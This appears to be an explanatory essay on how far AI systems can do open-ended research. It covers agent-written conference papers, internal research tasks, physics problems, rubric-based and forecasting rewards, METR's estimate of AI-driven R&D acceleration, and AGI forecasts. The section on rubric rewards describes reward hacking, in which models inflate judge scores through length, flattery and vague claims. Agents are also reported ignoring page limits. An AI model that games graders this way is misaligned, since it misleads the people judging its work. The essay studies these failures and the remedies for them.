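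The other two failings were less intellectual. The agents managed their resources badly. Both used less than half of their model credits, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer rejected the paper again. The agents also gradually stopped following instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages, but both papers ran onto a tenth, and the conference could have rejected them unread for that alone.

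To check whether the model or its software had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's software for running agents. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, a clear improvement, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with a few hundred dollars of that left for writing the paper.

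### Missing judgment, poor tools or biased graders?

Better software would probably fix some of these problems. A simple program can reject a ten-page paper or remind an agent how much money it has left. The software around Claude also had a bug that forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work each time. But the two papers were about equally bad despite the difference in restarts, and the repeat with Codex went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the software after some trial runs, but it made the kind of mistake it was supposed to fix, making sweeping changes based on a single example.

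The graders could have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some leading members of CRUX also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Blind review would have its own problems, because conference reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

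However, bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and had no rival paper to defend. These reviewers did not read a good paper for comparison, so nobody knows whether they recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. (One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.) Showing the same reviewers the human-written papers, without saying who wrote what, would be an easy way to find out.

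That leaves missing judgment as the best explanation of the worst mistakes, although the models could often state what was wrong. Similarly, in the experiment with invented words, GPT-5-mini usually recognised that a fact weakened its conclusion but seldom withdrew the conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree about whether to call the problem poor judgment, a lack of creativity or getting locked into a belief. The study's design may have made the problem worse, since each agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed.

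The study doesn't show how people would have done under the same conditions. The original papers took months, and few researchers could produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. But the agents stopped with most of their money unspent, so lack of time doesn't explain their failure. A more serious limit is that two papers can't represent all of research, and both came from a field where originality matters a lot. Many useful projects need less originality, and a similar agent from the same group had earlier built and released an iPhone app by itself.

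### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Evidence from everyday work is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second kind as core software engineering.

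These success rates don't divide simply between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment. Engineers can in principle check code for serving models by running it and measuring its speed, yet AI had a lower success rate on it than on deciding whether a training run has gone wrong, which seems closer to diagnosis. Perhaps training runs fail in familiar ways, while code for a large system depends on a lot of local knowledge that nobody has written down. Even when a type of task is easy to check during an AI's training, the AI isn't guaranteed to succeed at it in a particular workplace.

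The figures also depend on what researchers chose to delegate. People hand over work they think an agent can do, so 46% probably overstates success on all tasks of that length. But if they have started delegating harder tasks since March, the rise from 23% understates the improvement. Agents don't need to succeed every time to be useful to someone who can check their work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

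A success rate of just under half on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a time horizon of roughly that length, far below METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. By that measure, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmarks.

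That is probably right, but part of the gap may come from differences in whose time was measured. A researcher who knows the company's code might do in three hours what would take an equally skilled outsider two days. Naam's benchmark horizons were also converted from Epoch AI's general index, not measured directly by METR.

Naam also argues that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than such forecasts imply. At the 50% level, the difference in pace looks smaller. In the logistic formula with *b* set to 1, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by task length. The odds for OpenAI's agents rose from 0.23 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.30 to 0.46 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.85, so the horizon grew about 2.85-fold in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. METR's figure is 3.6 months. This estimate can't settle the dispute because it depends on the assumed steepness and on the mix of tasks staying the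 same, but it suggests that agents can be far behind their benchmark results in real work and still be improving quickly.

OpenAI's researchers still make the more open-ended decisions, setting priorities and choosing which ideas and results to pursue. In September, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

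### Theoretical physics

Physicists have found the same division in a more mathematical field. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished results that would each take a leading expert about a day to work out. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models could solve about 60% of these problems in September. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

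Raju's team then gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and in several cases it was right. According to 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, at a cost of less than $3 per problem. Graders can underrate AI even when they are experts marking their own problems. The physicists could settle the disagreement by redoing the calculation, but no calculation could have shown who was right if an agent in the CRUX study had claimed that its paper was better than the graders thought.

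Raju does not plan a second edition of the test. He thinks AI can now do nearly all the well-defined calculations that people can do, and that the remaining problems are open research questions, which have no known answers to mark against. Physicists already use models to reproduce papers, look for errors in old ones and work on several approaches at once. The number of new papers in high-energy theory rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026.

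虎嗅网 puts physics six to twelve months behind mathematics and reports that AI has made no major discovery that physicists generally recognise. Even the proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mostly confirmed what physicists had long assumed. One researcher has used Astra to work out a new proposal for quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. No experiment can currently establish whether the proposal is correct, and neither can a proof checker, because a calculation can show that a theory is consistent but not that it describes the universe.

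### Agents that choose their own problems

GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to answer the TabPFN question, has done better with more freedom. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) assigned a topic or a whole field to groups of agents, some running on Sol, and told them to make correct and useful progress without stopping. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a proof assistant confirmed some of the results.

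Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical research in fields like the ones they tested. That may be true, but their test was easier than CRUX's. Their agents could work on anything in a field, so they could drop the questions they couldn't answer and write up the ones they could, whereas the CRUX agents had to answer somebody else's question. Work in these fields could also be checked by proof or computation, but Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review of the output would take them months, and they don't yet know how much of it is new.

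AI is less useful in open-ended work when it produces results faster than anyone can judge them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### The trend over 2026

When researchers have measured the same kind of work twice this year, AI has usually improved fast. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, and the best score on Raju's problems rose by about 30 percentage points within weeks. In First Proof, the number of problems that at least one system solved rose from seven to ten. But in every case somebody had already defined the tasks, and experts can confirm the answers to most of them.

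There is much less evidence of a trend in how well AI chooses data, abandons bad ideas and judges importance. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing than in the main runs. More reasoning therefore helped, but it did not remove the main failings. The repeat with Sol used better data, but a single project can't show whether newer models choose data better in general.

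Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation found in one model is evidence about that model on that date, while later models tend to build on a measured ability. This caution applies to the CRUX study, which appeared in August. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model even then, and both companies have released better models since. In METR's more recent results, from November, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. CRUX plans more shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models show the same failings, the failings will be harder to attribute to a single generation of models.

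## Can the methods that worked in mathematics be extended to other analysis?

AI got good at mathematics by practising on huge numbers of problems and earning a reward for each right answer. To train it the same way for hospital inquiries, developers need a substitute for the proof checker. They can have another AI model grade the work, or restate the problem so that a computer can check the answer. They can also use AI to speed up AI research, hoping to find better training methods.

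### Turning a marking list into a reward

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should do, like an examiner's marking scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write one for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. Each rubric has 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, and each criterion has a number for its importance: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it concerns avoiding a common mistake. Another model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is then

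importance of the criteria met ÷ importance of all the criteria.

If the only criterion is that the answer is right, this is the 1-or-0 reward used in mathematics.

Here is an invented rubric for reports on a hospital's rising death rate, with the scores of two reports.

| Criterion | Importance | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates observed deaths from expected deaths | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
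| Checks for changes in record-keeping | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers causes outside the hospital | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Compares the hospital with similar ones | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids treating the rate alone as proof of bad care | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 2.9 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 0.74 | 3.0 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 0.77 |

Report B makes the mistake most likely to mislead the hospital's board, but it earns the higher reward, so training would make reports like it more common. Raising the importance of the last criterion above 1.0 would fix this, but whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate the problem.

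Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, instead of using the formula. They tested small models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A model trained by a judge with no rubric scored 23.9%. Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric written without one raised the score to about 32%, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. So rubrics help outside mathematics, but they help most when somebody has already answered the question well.

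Rubrics can also train a model to plan research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had AI models extract research goals from published papers, along with ten things a good plan for each goal should include. The model being trained saw only the goal, while a frozen copy of it used the list to grade the plans. Checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan, so a grader can be useful even if it is no more capable than the model it grades.

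Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals. AI judges found relative improvements of 12–22% across the fields tested, which included medicine, and training in one field also helped in others. These results are encouraging because the agents in the CRUX study were weak at planning research. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would lead to better research.

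The lists also reflect the methods that the papers happened to use. One goal was to improve the instructions that AI models use for operating software, and its rubric required the method to decide when to stop by comparing successive versions. A plan with a different but equally good stopping rule could lose the point. Lean, by contrast, accepts a valid proof even if nobody has thought of its method before. Rubrics are therefore better for teaching a model existing expertise than for rewarding it when it goes beyond that expertise.

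### Learning to please the grader

A model can also raise its reward without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias arises because judges tend to overrate features such as length, flattery and an answer's assurances that it is correct. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and adding these features is often easier than improving quality. In the hospital example, an analyst might need a week to investigate causes outside the hospital, but writing a vague sentence about "local factors" takes seconds. A lenient judge would add 0.7 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 0.18 to the reward for either.

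Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training copies of a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they had three leading models recheck the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share of new credits in medicine that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

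The medical copy with the weak judge also eventually got worse on HealthBench, losing a quarter of its earlier gain, while the copy with the strong judge kept improving. In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had two parts and the answer satisfied only one.

In the earlier calculation, the fallible judge made mistakes at a fixed rate. Training is riskier because the model learns to produce more answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

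A better judge reduces this problem but can't fix a gap in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, but judges comparing answers without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Doctors might have judged differently, but a drop in accuracy is a bad sign in medicine.

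Researchers have found several partial remedies. Goel and colleagues limited the length of the final plan, because longer plans meet more criteria by chance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes hiding a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one team got better results from combining rubrics with checkable rewards than from using either alone. AI judges should also improve as AI models do. But if a judge sees only a patient's notes, it may miss an unrecorded trip to Ghana, just as the model it is grading may.

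### Forecasts as practice problems

Forecasts can be scored without a judge by comparing them with what happens. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model to predict past events using only information from before they happened. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error halved. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

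The Brier score is hard to game. If an event's true chance is *q* and the model says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model's expected score is best (lowest) when it forecasts exactly *q*, and exaggerating makes that score worse.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm often used for mathematics, spoils this property because it divides by the variation in a group's rewards. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the model's forecasts all lie close to that. If the event happens, their Brier scores differ only slightly, but if it doesn't, they differ about four times as much. Dividing by the variation therefore gives the cases where the event happened four times too much influence, and pushes the model towards a forecast of

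(0.8 × 4) ÷ (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 94%.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed this problem and left out the division. The problem arises only when the same answer can earn different rewards, which doesn't happen with proofs because luck doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

AlphaBet also trains the model to find its own evidence. For each of 1,028 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, the model searched for news articles and made forecasts on several dates before the event. On a later set of questions, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than the Brier scores given earlier because they add up the errors for every possible outcome. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The model got better at turning evidence into probabilities and at finding evidence, a skill that analysts need but mathematics problems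 rarely test.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model in a similar way and compared it with Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions. The small model scored 0.254 and Claude scored 0.256, effectively a tie, but the small model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

### What restating a problem leaves out

To turn a question into a forecast, someone has to list the possible outcomes and specify how to decide which one occurred. A hospital board that wants to know why deaths rose could ask instead whether the mortality ratio will be below 110 next year. That question has a definite answer, but a model could predict it correctly from the hospital's plan to change its record-keeping, without any information about whether patients are safe.

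Forecasting also gives a model far less practice than mathematics does. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 new questions a day, but it can't reward the model until the outcomes are known. Developers can avoid the wait by training on past events, but AlphaBet had only about a thousand to learn from, whereas AlphaProof had some 80 million formal problems.

Each outcome is also a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, whereas Lean can tell a valid proof from an invalid one in a single check. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take more than 300 independent questions for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error.

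Developers can also restate a problem as a simulation or a program. A simulation gives quick feedback, but Goel and colleagues note that "most science cannot be bottled into a predefined sandbox" and that a faithful simulator is not feasible in fields like medicine. Tests can confirm that a program calculates a mortality ratio correctly, but not that the ratio is the right measure to use.

### Using AI to speed up AI research

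Even if these methods have limits, AI might help researchers invent better ones. AI research is a promising place to start because much of it can be checked. For example, a researcher can change how a model trains and test whether its scores rise.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of them concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

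Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

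Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR saw no bottleneck holding back further progress, but Anthropic also removed details of the bottlenecks METR had considered. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

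There is some reason to trust that judgment, because METR took no payment and published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. For example, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold the company had set.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a strong case that the speed-up could feed on itself. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument starts from the claim that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. With simple numbers, it goes like this:

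1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it without extra computing power takes nine times the labour.
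3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, though METR gave those polls little weight. The second step matters most and is the least certain. If labour accounted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times the labour.

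Better AI would then speed up researchers further, which would produce better AI sooner. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion and points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so at least one well-informed forecaster had underestimated the pace.

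The benefit of faster AI research to analysis in general depends on what is speeding up. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and warned that it might not carry over to messier ones. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Faster research would help with hospital inquiries if it led to a method that learns from a few cases with slow and noisy feedback. Such a method must be possible, because good doctors and analysts learn from far fewer cases than AI models do. But nothing in METR's public evidence shows that AI is close to finding one.

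### Predictions of general ability

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a model that knows only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is hard because the model would have to form new concepts as well as solve a stated problem.

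Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, another co-founder, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%. The best argument for taking this seriously is Legg's record. In 2011, long before modern language models, his forecast for human-level AI centred on 2028, based largely on the expected growth of computing power. Few forecasts from that time have held up so well. But minimal AGI means matching what people can typically do, so Legg could be right even if AI still analysed hospital data worse than a good specialist.

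Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that most attempts to measure progress towards self-improving AI use tasks that are easy to check, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of research. The CRUX study and METR's judgment tasks support the claim that there is a gap, but it is less certain that the gap is growing, since CRUX has published only one round of research projects.

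They also distinguish what AI can do from what it changes. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to know whether computer simulations could safely replace some of the testing.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a word problem that asks for the total number of kiwis a boy picks if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are rather small. The size of those five doesn't affect the answer, 190, but irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse. Mitchell also describes a network that seemed good at recognising skin cancer but had partly learned to detect rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of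 malignant growths.

Mitchell's claim is too strong as a description of benchmark scores, which correlate about as highly across AI models as school marks do across pupils. The kiwi result also comes from models that are now old. Her point holds up better as a warning about individual answers. A model can have a high average and still fail in ways that nobody would expect from a person with the same score. Those failures are hard to catch in fields where answers can't be checked quickly.

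### Overturned claims and slow feedback

People have often been wrong about what AI could not do. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, collects examples:

- In 2016, the best programs in a contest barely beat chance at working out what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Programs reached 90% on such sentences by 2019.
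- The creators of the MATH benchmark predicted that reaching human level would require new breakthroughs. Scores shot up soon afterwards with only minor changes in method.
- In early 2023, an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029. GPT-4 got an A three months later.
- An entrepreneur offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a general-purpose language model to do a task meant to test long-term reasoning. Somebody claimed the money within two days.

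This is good evidence against claims that AI will never do a particular task. It is weaker evidence that AI will soon be good at everything, because most of these tasks had known answers, so developers could measure progress. The economics exam comes closest to a test of judgment, but its author had already decided what to ask. Karnofsky also notes that researchers tend to design benchmarks that are hard but not out of reach, which makes rapid progress more likely.

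Confident predictions that AI would surpass people have also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also advise other doctors and decide which scans to do.

Slow feedback also limits human experts, so AI may outperform them even with little practice, as simple formulas did in Paul Meehl's review. But Meehl could compare the formulas with clinicians only because someone had recorded the patients' outcomes. If nobody establishes why a hospital's death rate rose, we can't tell whether the AI or the analyst was right.
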